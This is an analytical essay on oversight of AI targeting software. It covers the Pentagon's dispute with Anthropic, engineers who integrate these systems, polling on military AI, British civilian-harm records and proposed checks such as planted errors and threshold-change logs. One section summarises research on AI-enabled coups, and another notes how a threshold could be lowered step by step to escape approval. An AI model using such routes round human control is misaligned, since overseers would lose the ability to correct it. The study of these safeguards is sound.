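The Pentagon had a serious argument that the elected government, rather than a supplier such as Anthropic, should decide how the country fights. Most people would not want to give an arms manufacturer the power to forbid a use of its product in the middle of a war. But this argument depends on voters, or at least their representatives, being able to find out what the policy is, and an unpublished targeting doctrine makes that harder.

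The limit in Anthropic's contract forced the Pentagon to ask the company for a change. Because Anthropic refused publicly, journalists, members of Congress and delegates to the United Nations talks in Geneva all heard about the request. If the contract had allowed any lawful use from the start, the Pentagon could have revised its policy later without asking any supplier.

Limits of this kind have become harder to keep. On 5 June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. Each supplier also has less leverage when there are several. Fudan University researchers make this point about Google, which reportedly signed a classified agreement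 in April for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. Here too, the Pentagon will most likely decide what is appropriate.

A law would be harder to change quietly than a contract or a directive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write Directive 3000.09 into statute, so that the Pentagon could not weaken it alone. The Pentagon has shown some willingness to proceed without Congress in related matters. According to a November memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent obtained, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

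### The engineers in between

After a company builds a model and before an officer uses it, engineers fit it into an existing organisation. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls these engineers integrators. They help decide what the system is for, connect it to other sources of intelligence, train its users and maintain it afterwards. In the US military, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office seems to lead this work.

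Müller and colleagues write about systems that advise leaders on whether to go to war, but targeting software needs the same work. Someone has to translate "military vehicle" into a list of labels, choose which database the software treats as correct, and set its initial cut-off. The people who do this would be the first to know if any of it changed. They may also be the only ones who understand that a technical change has altered the policy, since developers usually know little about the law of war and officers usually know little about the model.

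Few outsiders know about integrators, the people who connect a system's design to its users. Müller and colleagues observe that when a system fails, people blame either a design fault or user error, which leaves out the integrators. NATO's public summary of its AI strategy throughout discusses developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in connection with making different systems work together.

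In principle, integrators have some bargaining power because nobody can use the system until they have installed it. Müller and colleagues leave open whether integrators could or should use that power to influence decisions on war. In practice, integrators are often in a weak position because many work on temporary contracts, and a minister or general who dislikes their advice can overrule or dismiss them. People in that position tend to keep quiet about problems. Users also push for simplicity. When the US military tried out planning software in 2003, its users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the tool's richer options. An integrator who meets such a request with a single cut-off and a default value is making a choice that the users may never review.

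*Integrators at War* relies on reasoning and historical comparison, and has no data on how often integrators notice or object to a change of policy. It argues well that they could act as a check, but gives much less support for the claim that they do so in practice.

### When fewer people have to agree

Governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their decisions. David Hume wrote in the 1740s that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. In August 1991 hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup failed within three days.

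Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on leaders' power by letting them replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they now need. The same reasoning applies to smaller changes of policy. In the 2003 Iraq war, a commander who wanted to strike on weaker evidence would have had to instruct much of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people. The army's exercises with Maven used about twenty people. If the standard of evidence is a software setting, one administrator may be able to change it.

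Refusal was never a very reliable check. In Milgram's best-known experiment, 65 percent of people obeyed to the end, and everyone needed to carry out the secret raids on Cambodia cooperated for the 14 months they lasted. Knight did his job and burned the papers, but he mattered because he knew about the raids. Even people who will obey an order have to be told what it is, and each of them can later describe it to a senator, a reporter or a court. Automation would reduce the number of these witnesses well before it removed the last person able to refuse.

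Automation also puts new people in a position to refuse, including integrators and the staff of AI companies. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, and Anthropic gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its two limits. So far the Pentagon has been able to work around these refusals more easily than a mutiny, because it found another supplier. Unlike many refusals by soldiers, though, these were public.

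### Settings that leave a record

Software arguably makes policy easier to check. When two thousand people decide what counts as a launcher, the real rule is a collection of habits that no one has written down. It can drift as experienced staff leave, and nobody can say when it changed. Software can instead apply a cut-off stored as a number in a file, and a well-run system records who changed that number, when, and its old and new values.

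An inspector can also rerun a program. If the commander in the invented example wants to know what lowering the cut-off changed, an analyst can run the same images with both cut-offs and list each of the 600 extra vehicles. Nobody could ask two thousand people to repeat last month's decisions under last year's instructions. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about discrimination in 2018. A manager who rejects a job applicant may not know the real reason, but investigators can give an algorithm altered applications and see how its decisions change.

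Colorado partly supports this view. Citron could report 900 wrong rules because someone could compare the code with the law line by line. Caseworkers misapplying the rules from memory might have made as many mistakes, but nobody could have counted them.

Even so, a record is only useful to someone who is allowed to see it and has a reason to look. The 2019 note about the school in Minab, for example, never reached the target database. Modern models are also harder to read than Colorado's code. An auditor can see that a supplier replaced one version with another, but no line in the new version defines a launcher. The auditor has to test it on many examples, which may not include the cases that matter.

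The directive requires data and technology to be auditable, which would help if the rule covered the right software. The House version of the defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change".

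### Secrecy or software

Secrecy explains most of these cases better than automation does. Nixon hid the Cambodian raids with forged reports, which would have worked nearly as well on paper as in a computer. Israel's order was an ordinary one that the army did not publish. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine is about AI, but outsiders missed it because they did not have access to it.

Secrecy about targeting is also older than the current software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 230-page Pentagon manual from 2016 on how to develop and check targets. The manual was unclassified, but the Pentagon restricted it to official use, and the public saw it only after someone disclosed it. Armed forces have reasons to keep targeting rules secret, since an enemy who knows them could, for instance, park a launcher where a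 strike would be expected to kill more civilians than the rules allow.

Critics responded quickly to recent American policies on military automation when they could read them. NSPM-11, issued in 2026, became public at once and told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American and allied troops and asked what he would do if a revision cut testing or limited human judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported similar worries among other Democrats. When the Pentagon loosened the same directive in 2023, it published the text, and Klare (2023) discussed it within weeks in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. The 2026 targeting doctrine, by contrast, went about two months without public debate, until somebody showed it to Bloomberg.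 The comparison is rough, because the directive was already famous and a president's order attracts attention.

Colorado is the only case in which automation was the main reason the change went unnoticed. Its laws were public and nobody was trying to hide anything, but the policy changed anyway because the rules actually applied were in code that officials did not read.

In military software the two problems can combine. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025), which is about AI systems that are hard to understand inside a government that already keeps its decisions secret. The Brennan Center estimates that the American military has spent at least $75 billion on AI since 2016, a total that leaves out secret programmes. Colorado's errors were discovered because applicants could see the results and the law. Most outsiders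 can see neither in a targeting system, and the insiders who can may not understand the code.

No public case yet shows an armed force's software applying a changed rule without its operators knowing. One may exist, since the conditions that would allow such a change would also help conceal it. So far, though, the military evidence for premise 4 concerns citizens and legislators rather than operators. The Cambodia case shows that a war policy can change while the procedure stays the same, and the Colorado case shows that software can change a policy without anyone deciding to change it. The compliance argument needs both to happen in the same system, which is plausible for software like Maven, but no one has documented it.

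## What citizens know and whether they object

Premise 5 of the compliance argument holds that citizens see less of the war process than operators do and seldom object to it. The first part is hard to dispute. The officers who bombed Cambodia and those who applied Israel's looser limits on civilian deaths knew their orders, but citizens had no chance to judge either change at the time. The second part is difficult to test because people can stay quiet for different reasons.

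Citizens may approve of what their armed forces are doing, not know about it, or object but see no way to act. Only ignorance fits the argument's conclusion that policy can change without the people concerned ever judging it. People who hear about a lower threshold and approve of it, or object to it but think protest is useless, have still judged the change.

Each explanation predicts something different.

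| Why people are quiet | When pollsters ask | When people learn more | When acting becomes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approve | Most support the policy | Support holds | Little changes |
| They do not know | Many have no opinion, and wording sways the rest | Some begin to object | Little changes until they learn more |
| They object but see no way to act | Most oppose the policy | Opposition holds | Protests, letters and votes increase |

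Any country will have people of all three kinds. The same person may also oppose a war and know that the air force uses AI in it, but never have heard of a confidence threshold.

### Six uses of AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on approval. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Only the last three days of the survey overlapped with the war against Iran.

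Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 as the midpoint. Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not. Within each group, the uses are listed by how much of the decision the AI takes over, from least to most. The last column shows the average score across all nine countries.

| Use of AI | US | UK | China | Nine countries |
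|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

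In every country, people rated lethal uses lower on average than non-lethal ones. More automation made little difference to ratings of non-lethal uses but lowered ratings of lethal ones, most sharply when no human was involved. Even so, only the British rated the fully autonomous system below the midpoint of the scale. Identifying targets for air strikes, which is close to what Maven does, scored above the midpoint in every country.

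This apparent approval is not very consistent with the other answers. Americans agreed strongly (6.05 out of 7) that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they rated a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" slightly above the midpoint. One reason may be that the question called it a defence system; Jungherr and colleagues expect more resistance to an offensive weapon. Another may be that many people had never thought about such a system and formed an opinion while answering.

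Optimism about AI in general best predicted the answers, which supports this second reading. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether AI would help the economy, government planning, political parties and humanity's response to existential threats. People one standard deviation more optimistic on these questions rated the six military uses 0.63 points higher on average. People one standard deviation more hawkish, meaning more ready to use military force, rated them only 0.23 points higher. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference to the overall rating, although it lowered the score of the fully autonomous system by 0.17 points. Many people seem to have applied their opinion of AI in ordinary life to a subject they knew little about.

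People who worried more about AI's risks were also slightly more willing to let armed forces use it. They may think their country needs AI because it is dangerous, or they may take AI more seriously in every respect.

The share of respondents who answered "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France, and about one in eight rated none of the six uses. These people tended to have stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons than the rest, so the averages probably overstate acceptance slightly.

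### Military need and enemy weapons

Earlier experiments also found that opinions on autonomous weapons depend on what people have just heard. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became more supportive of developing such weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. A 2025 Gallup poll, though not an experiment, found a similar pattern. In it, 39 percent of Americans favoured the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it, but 53 percent were in favour if other nations developed them first.

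Changing one's mind for these reasons can be sensible, since an enemy's weapons are relevant to what a country needs. But citizens usually learn about those weapons from their own government and can seldom check what it tells them. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it was behind. A government that wants approval for an autonomous weapon therefore has two effective arguments and controls much of the evidence for both.

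These studies concern whether to have a weapon at all. None asked people about a change in how an existing system chooses its targets, which is what the compliance argument is mostly about.

### Wars that cost little at home

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who had a say would hesitate to start a war, because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. If he was right, technology that spares them the fighting and the expense should make them less careful about going to war. John Mueller's study of the Korean and Vietnam wars, published in 1973, gave the idea some support by showing that Americans turned against both wars as their own casualties mounted.

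In survey experiments, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support the use of force with drones than with ground troops, though the effect varied with the circumstances.

Sarah Kreps made the parallel argument about money in *Taxing Wars* (2018). Governments used to raise taxes for wars, which gave voters a reason to ask what they were getting. The United States paid for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan largely by borrowing, and Kreps thinks voters followed the wars less closely as a result. In experiments in the United States and Britain, Kreps and Gustavo Flores-Macías found that people supported a war less if they expected to pay for it in taxes than if the government borrowed the money.

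Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, however, concluded that Americans will tolerate casualties in a war they expect to win, so a small death toll may matter less than Mueller's work suggests. Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found that support for drone strikes fell when people read that the strikes broke international law, even though no American pilot was at risk. People can evidently care about a war that doesn't endanger their own troops, but they need to be told what is wrong with it.

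Nearly all of this research measures whether people support military action, not how closely they scrutinize it. People may back a drone strike after thinking hard about it, or oppose a ground war only because they are afraid for a son in the army. Kreps's argument about voters' attention is closer to premise 5 but harder to test in a survey.

### The war with Iran

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 suggests that people don't always ignore wars fought from a distance. It opened with missiles and air strikes, and more Americans disapproved of it than approved from the start. Reuters' *One in Four Americans Support Strike on Iran* (2026) reports a poll, ending on the war's second day, in which 27 percent approved of the strikes that had killed Iran's leader, 43 percent disapproved and 29 percent were unsure. About nine in ten had heard at least a little about the strikes. Within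 a week, 56 percent opposed the military action and 44 percent supported it, according to Loffman's *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026). By late July, 64 percent thought the war had not been worth fighting (AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026)).

American presidents have often gained support at the start of a war, but the University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026) concludes that this did not happen here. Journalists mostly blamed the price of petrol, which rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. That would fit Kreps's theory, since people would be paying for the war at the pump instead of through taxes. But the study cautions against relying on that explanation alone, and the first weekend's poll supports this, because people already disapproved before they could have felt much of the cost.

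The risk to their own side still affected people's views. In a March poll covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about six in ten Americans opposed sending ground troops, while just under half opposed air strikes. About three in ten had no opinion on air strikes, so more people opposed them than supported them.

Resignation probably explains part of what happened next. *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* (Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz, 2026) found that most Americans thought the president needed Congress's approval before striking. He had not waited for it, and earlier attempts in Congress to restrict presidents' war powers had failed. Citizens who objected could tell a pollster, write to their representative or vote in the midterm elections eight months later.

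In the fourth week of the war, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Among those born from 1997 to 2008, 69 percent were opposed. In the oldest group, born before 1946, 47 percent supported it and 32 percent were opposed.

This response is much less favorable than the one Jungherr and colleagues got from Americans a few weeks earlier. The war and the bombing of the school in Minab may have changed people's minds, but the questions also differed. One asked about software that "identifies potential targets", which leaves the choice to somebody else, and the other about software that "selects" them, which may not. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the war to measure its effect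 on opinion.

In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from the advocacy group ARI, 75 percent of respondents agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. The Pentagon says people already make those decisions, so the result challenges the armed forces less than it might seem to. A more useful poll would tell half of its respondents that a person approves each target, and the other half that the person has about a minute to do it.

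### Before and after a disaster

The bombing of the school in Minab gave critics of AI targeting a case that was easy to understand. If citizens object only after such a bombing, premise 5 is roughly right, because a changed rule could stay in force until it caused a catastrophe that the press could see.

The best-known hearing on the subject in Washington took place on 16 September 2026, 200 days after the strike. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives with no authority over legislation, hosted it. A Democrat, James McGovern, and a Republican, Chris Smith, chair the commission together. Its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none of them from the Pentagon or Palantir. Two came from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the others from research institutes and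 a university.

The witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Members of Congress heard this central worry about human review in public, but the witness list included no one who could have told them how long reviewers spend on a target or what thresholds they use. In November, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and two colleagues were still drawing up questions for Congress to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*).

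Some objections came well before any disaster. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned, because they had found out what their employer was building. No one had publicly linked the project to a civilian death. In late February 2026, just before the war began, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the two limits that Anthropic wanted to keep in its Pentagon contract.

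ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll published two days before the war, found that 53 percent of respondents thought companies should be able to bar uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that in March nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic in its dispute with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

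So people need something they can see before they object, but it doesn't have to be a disaster. A leaked contract or a public refusal can be enough. The technology workers who objected also had a way to act on what they knew. A Google engineer in 2018 knew about the project, could discuss it with colleagues, and had skills that the company would have found hard to replace.

That advantage may not last. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next year it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and by April 2026 it had reportedly signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon. An engineer who saw this may keep quiet now, even if they object as strongly as in 2018.

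Premise 5 is wrong if it means that the public is passive about war, at least for Americans in 2026. It is more accurate about the rules inside the war process. People objected to a war, a contract and a type of weapon, all of which they had heard of. No pollster asked whether 0.8 was an acceptable confidence threshold for attacking a vehicle, because hardly anyone outside the armed forces knows what the threshold is or when it last changed.

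### What the British public can find out

Citizens could still judge such a rule by its results if they knew how many civilians the strikes had killed before and after it changed. Britain is a good test of whether citizens could find this out, because it has a free press, an active parliament, and armed forces that try hard to avoid killing civilians.

Britain claimed to have killed more than 4,000 fighters and one civilian in eight years of bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria (Airwars (2023)). The American-led coalition it belonged to has admitted to more than 1,400 civilian deaths. According to the British government, the civilian was on a motorbike that crossed into the strike area at the last moment on 26 March 2018. Even this death is in doubt, because the coalition reviewed the incident and found no civilian harm from a strike at that location.

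Britain and the United States have also counted casualties from the same strikes differently. Byline Times (2021) reported that, for three strikes Britain had confirmed as its own, the United States recorded 15 civilians killed and six injured, while Britain recorded none. Much of the difference arises because Britain requires more evidence before it accepts that a civilian has died. Raising this standard, like raising a threshold in targeting software, lowers the official toll without reducing the number of civilians killed.

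The charity Action on Armed Violence estimated that nine British strikes killed at least 29 civilians, and the Ministry of Defence replied that it had "no evidence" of any civilian deaths, Forces News reported. The ministry may be right about particular cases, since outside groups rely on local reports and cannot see the strike footage, but nobody outside the ministry can check its reasoning.

Airwars tried to do so by asking for the documents on the motorbike strike. The ministry refused, citing national security, and the case went to a tribunal in 2023. The London Review of Books' *Benefit of the Doubt* reports that a ministry official told the tribunal he did not know what standard of proof the armed forces used for civilian casualties. The tribunal eventually ruled for the ministry. But Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* reports that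 the judges thought the lack of any published procedure could undermine public confidence.

In April 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence released a summary of an independent study it had commissioned, *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026). Much of it is favourable. Legal advisers must take part in targeting decisions, analysts watch a site for long periods before a strike, and planners deliberately overestimate the likely harm. The study judged these precautions highly effective in recent operations.

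It also found that Britain has no central register of civilian harm, or even of alleged harm. When someone alleges that a strike killed civilians, experts compare the claim with strike records and usually dismiss it, often because British forces were not operating there, but they do not systematically record the allegation or their reasons. Many of the officials interviewed nevertheless took the absence of credible allegations as proof that the precautions worked. The precautions may well work, but that is hard to judge without a record of the allegations.

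Suppose British forces used the software from the earlier example, and lowering its threshold raised the number of vehicles attacked by mistake from 12 to 132. Relatives and local journalists might report many of the resulting deaths. The ministry would receive each report separately, and an expert would deal with it and move on. Neither the public nor the ministry would have a list that showed the increase.

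According to the study, today's careful checks would probably not last in a large, fast war, the kind that targeting software is meant for. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, also links Britain's plans for autonomous targeting to its failure to record civilian harm.

The study recommended a system to track harm and allegations, and officials are preparing advice for ministers on what to do next. The public will not see the full findings because the ministry considers them classified (Parallel Parliament's *Armed Conflict*). Airwars keeps its own public list, *UK Military*, of 11 incidents involving British forces.

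## Measures meant to keep human review working

The study recommended a register of civilian harm for Britain, which would help people learn from strikes that went wrong. Other proposals would help reviewers check better before a strike, or make sure that someone who can object is told when a rule changes. Armed forces have published few trials of any of these measures, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports.

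### Training on real failures

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but their training may not have been the reason. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested the effect of training more directly, with 24 people operating a simulated industrial plant while an automated aid diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid fail during training, and the others had only been told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but still not all of it.

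Analysts should probably train on images that the software got wrong, taken from the region where they will work. A general course may not help much, since the doctors in Pakistan who followed ChatGPT's errors had all completed one.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for what users must understand about a system. They note that drivers often receive new driver-assistance features through a software update, with written notes and no exam. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system tended to trust other systems just as much. An analyst might similarly carry over her trust after a model update or a move to a new country, so she would need to requalify each time, which takes time from her work. A written exam would also miss much of the problem, as it would have with Mosier's pilots.

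### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw an AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. This second group followed wrong suggestions less often. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

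Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first can therefore make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. It did not slow the radiologists down.

A targeting cell could hide the software's label and score until the analyst had typed her own answer, but it could not easily hide the yellow box, because she uses it to find the truck. An analyst in a hurry might also type "launcher" every time and wait for the software's answer. Her supervisors could detect this by checking whether she ever gives different first answers for launchers and hay wagons.

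### Confidence, explanations and old data

In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with a decision aid. Pilots who saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. In a 2024 study of 404 people answering medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that participants agreed less with an AI search engine and got more questions right when its answers began with "I'm not sure, but", although they still accepted some wrong answers.

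Confidence scores can mislead if they do not match how often the software is right. In the earlier example, half of the vehicles that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were not launchers. An analyst who read the score as a probability would have expected only 10 to 20 percent of the identifications to be wrong. To correct this, an armed force has to check the scores against what the vehicles really were, in the place where it uses the software, and repeat the check after each update.

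Explaining a machine's advice to reviewers is a more doubtful remedy. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on law school admission test questions and on whether product reviews were positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

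Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73 percent of cases correctly without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI when clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. The maps often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have revealed the bias.

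An explanation can help a reviewer when it makes the AI's answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. In targeting, a link to the newest image of a building would probably help more than a fluent paragraph about why the building is a target.

In a case like the school in Minab, the software could display the date of the latest evidence. That would take little work, but if most records are old, analysts will see old dates on most targets and learn to click past them. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update, but Kahn and colleagues report that the instructions were easy to ignore.

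A stricter rule would block a strike request until someone attaches a recent image. Commanders would need an exception for urgent targets, and the share of strikes that used it would show how much the rule still mattered.

### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could test its reviewers the same way by planting farm trucks labelled as launchers. To measure errors of omission, it could also remove the yellow box from a known launcher.

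A commander can use the catch rate for planted errors to estimate how many real errors analysts missed, which the number of rejections alone does not show. In the earlier example, analysts rejected 18 of 300 flagged vehicles. If they caught 60 percent of planted errors, those 18 were probably about 60 percent of the real errors, so there would have been about 30 in total and analysts would have missed about 12. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that analysts reject no real launchers.

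A useful measurement of the catch rate requires many planted cases. The table's figures are based on an assumed true catch rate of 80 percent and ten minutes of review per case.

| Planted cases | Margin of error (95% confidence) | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 18 percentage points | 3.3 hours |
| 100 | about 8 points | 16.7 hours |
| 400 | about 4 points | 66.7 hours |

Planted tests may be worth the time they take, because Anthropic learned how rarely Claude Code users stopped a dangerous command only by planting commands in a test.

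People can learn to spot familiar fakes and still miss something new. In 2015 the American press reported that undercover government testers got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners regularly saw planted images. Those attempts also tested body searches, so the results are not directly comparable with screeners' scores on planted images. Somebody outside the targeting cell should choose the planted cases, because a commander whose reputation depends on the catch rate has a reason to make them easy. The system must also withdraw every planted target before anyone can fire at it.

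### Limits on pace

American rules limit a laboratory technician to 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. Congress demanded limits in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked technicians were missing cancers. In 2010, Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues published a study of technicians who used an imaging system that picked out the areas to look at, much as Maven does. Accuracy fell significantly when workloads rose above 100 slides a day. The study was small, but the technicians' work was unusually similar to that of an analyst checking the boxes Maven draws.

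The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before a weapon attacks autonomously. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defence, such as shooting down a missile. Five seconds would prevent the fastest approvals, but it is only a quarter of the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described spending on each name flagged by Lavender.

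A limit on cases per hour would suit decision-support systems better. If each analyst took no more than six cases an hour, a cell of twenty could handle 120, far fewer than the thousand decisions that US Army leaders hoped for. The army would have to hire more analysts or accept fewer strikes. An analyst could still leave a case open while doing something else, so a limit works best alongside planted errors.

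### Protecting people who stop an action

On American aircraft carriers, even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm described in 1995 how a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck. Airborne planes had to divert to bases on land until the crew found it. The seaman was commended at a ceremony the next day, whereas Harold Hering lost his Air Force career for asking a question in class.

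American civil aviation has a formal version of this protection. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own unintentional violations to NASA, and those who do so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

These are precedents rather than trials, and it is harder to protect someone who stops a strike than someone who stops a landing. Everyone on a carrier agrees that a loose tool can wreck an engine. But if an analyst stops a strike on a real launcher, it may later be used to kill people, and her superiors will find that hard to forgive. A rule could shield her as long as she acted in good faith and recorded her reasons. If nobody used the rule during a year of thousands of strikes, it would probably offer no protection in practice.

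### Logs, approvals and audits

An analyst who checks every truck perfectly may still not know that somebody has lowered the threshold. Armed forces could require a log of every change to a threshold or model, giving the reason for it and comparing the old and new versions on the same images. This would take little extra work for any system that already keeps version records, but somebody outside the team that made the changes would have to read the log.

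Requiring separate approval for a change to the targeting threshold would give someone a duty to read the proposal. Banks often stop the employee who requests a large payment from also approving it. Similarly, a commander who wants more targets could be required to get a second office's consent before lowering the threshold.

In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported from surveys that software teams needing an outside body's approval for changes worked more slowly and had no fewer failed changes. Those bodies were trying to prevent outages in systems they did not know well. Outside approval may work better for deciding whether to accept more mistaken strikes, because a general or a military lawyer can judge that without reading code.

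To save time, the second office could approve a range in advance and let staff adjust the threshold within it. The range would have to limit the total change since the last approval. Otherwise somebody could lower the threshold by a hundredth each week without ever needing approval.

Outside auditors could check whether the log is accurate. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered their software, so the low number may reflect evasion or a narrow law. A military would have the same discretion if it decided which of its systems needed an audit.

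Even a good audit may change little. The US government's audit office cast doubt on the Patriot missile system's Gulf War record in 1992, but eleven years later the Army was still training crews to trust the system.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to list a system's known failures and suitable uses, and describe its training data. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing whose organisers said that buyers specify during military procurement how people and machines will work together. But a certificate would describe only the version the supplier submitted, so later updates could make the certificate out of date.

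Investigations of civilian harm can expose a bad rule after all these checks have failed, but only if investigators know which software version and threshold the force was using and have evidence from the ground. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths and found only one in which investigators had visited the site. Site visits are expensive and sometimes dangerous, but an assessor who sees only the drone footage may repeat the mistake that led to the strike.

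### What Congress can require

Since December 2023, US law has required the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days of making it. This takes little effort and makes it harder to revise the directive secretly. But the notice can come after the change, and it goes to the committees rather than to the public. The requirement also doesn't cover changes to the joint targeting doctrine or to a threshold in Maven.

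The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June 2026 would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The bill would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

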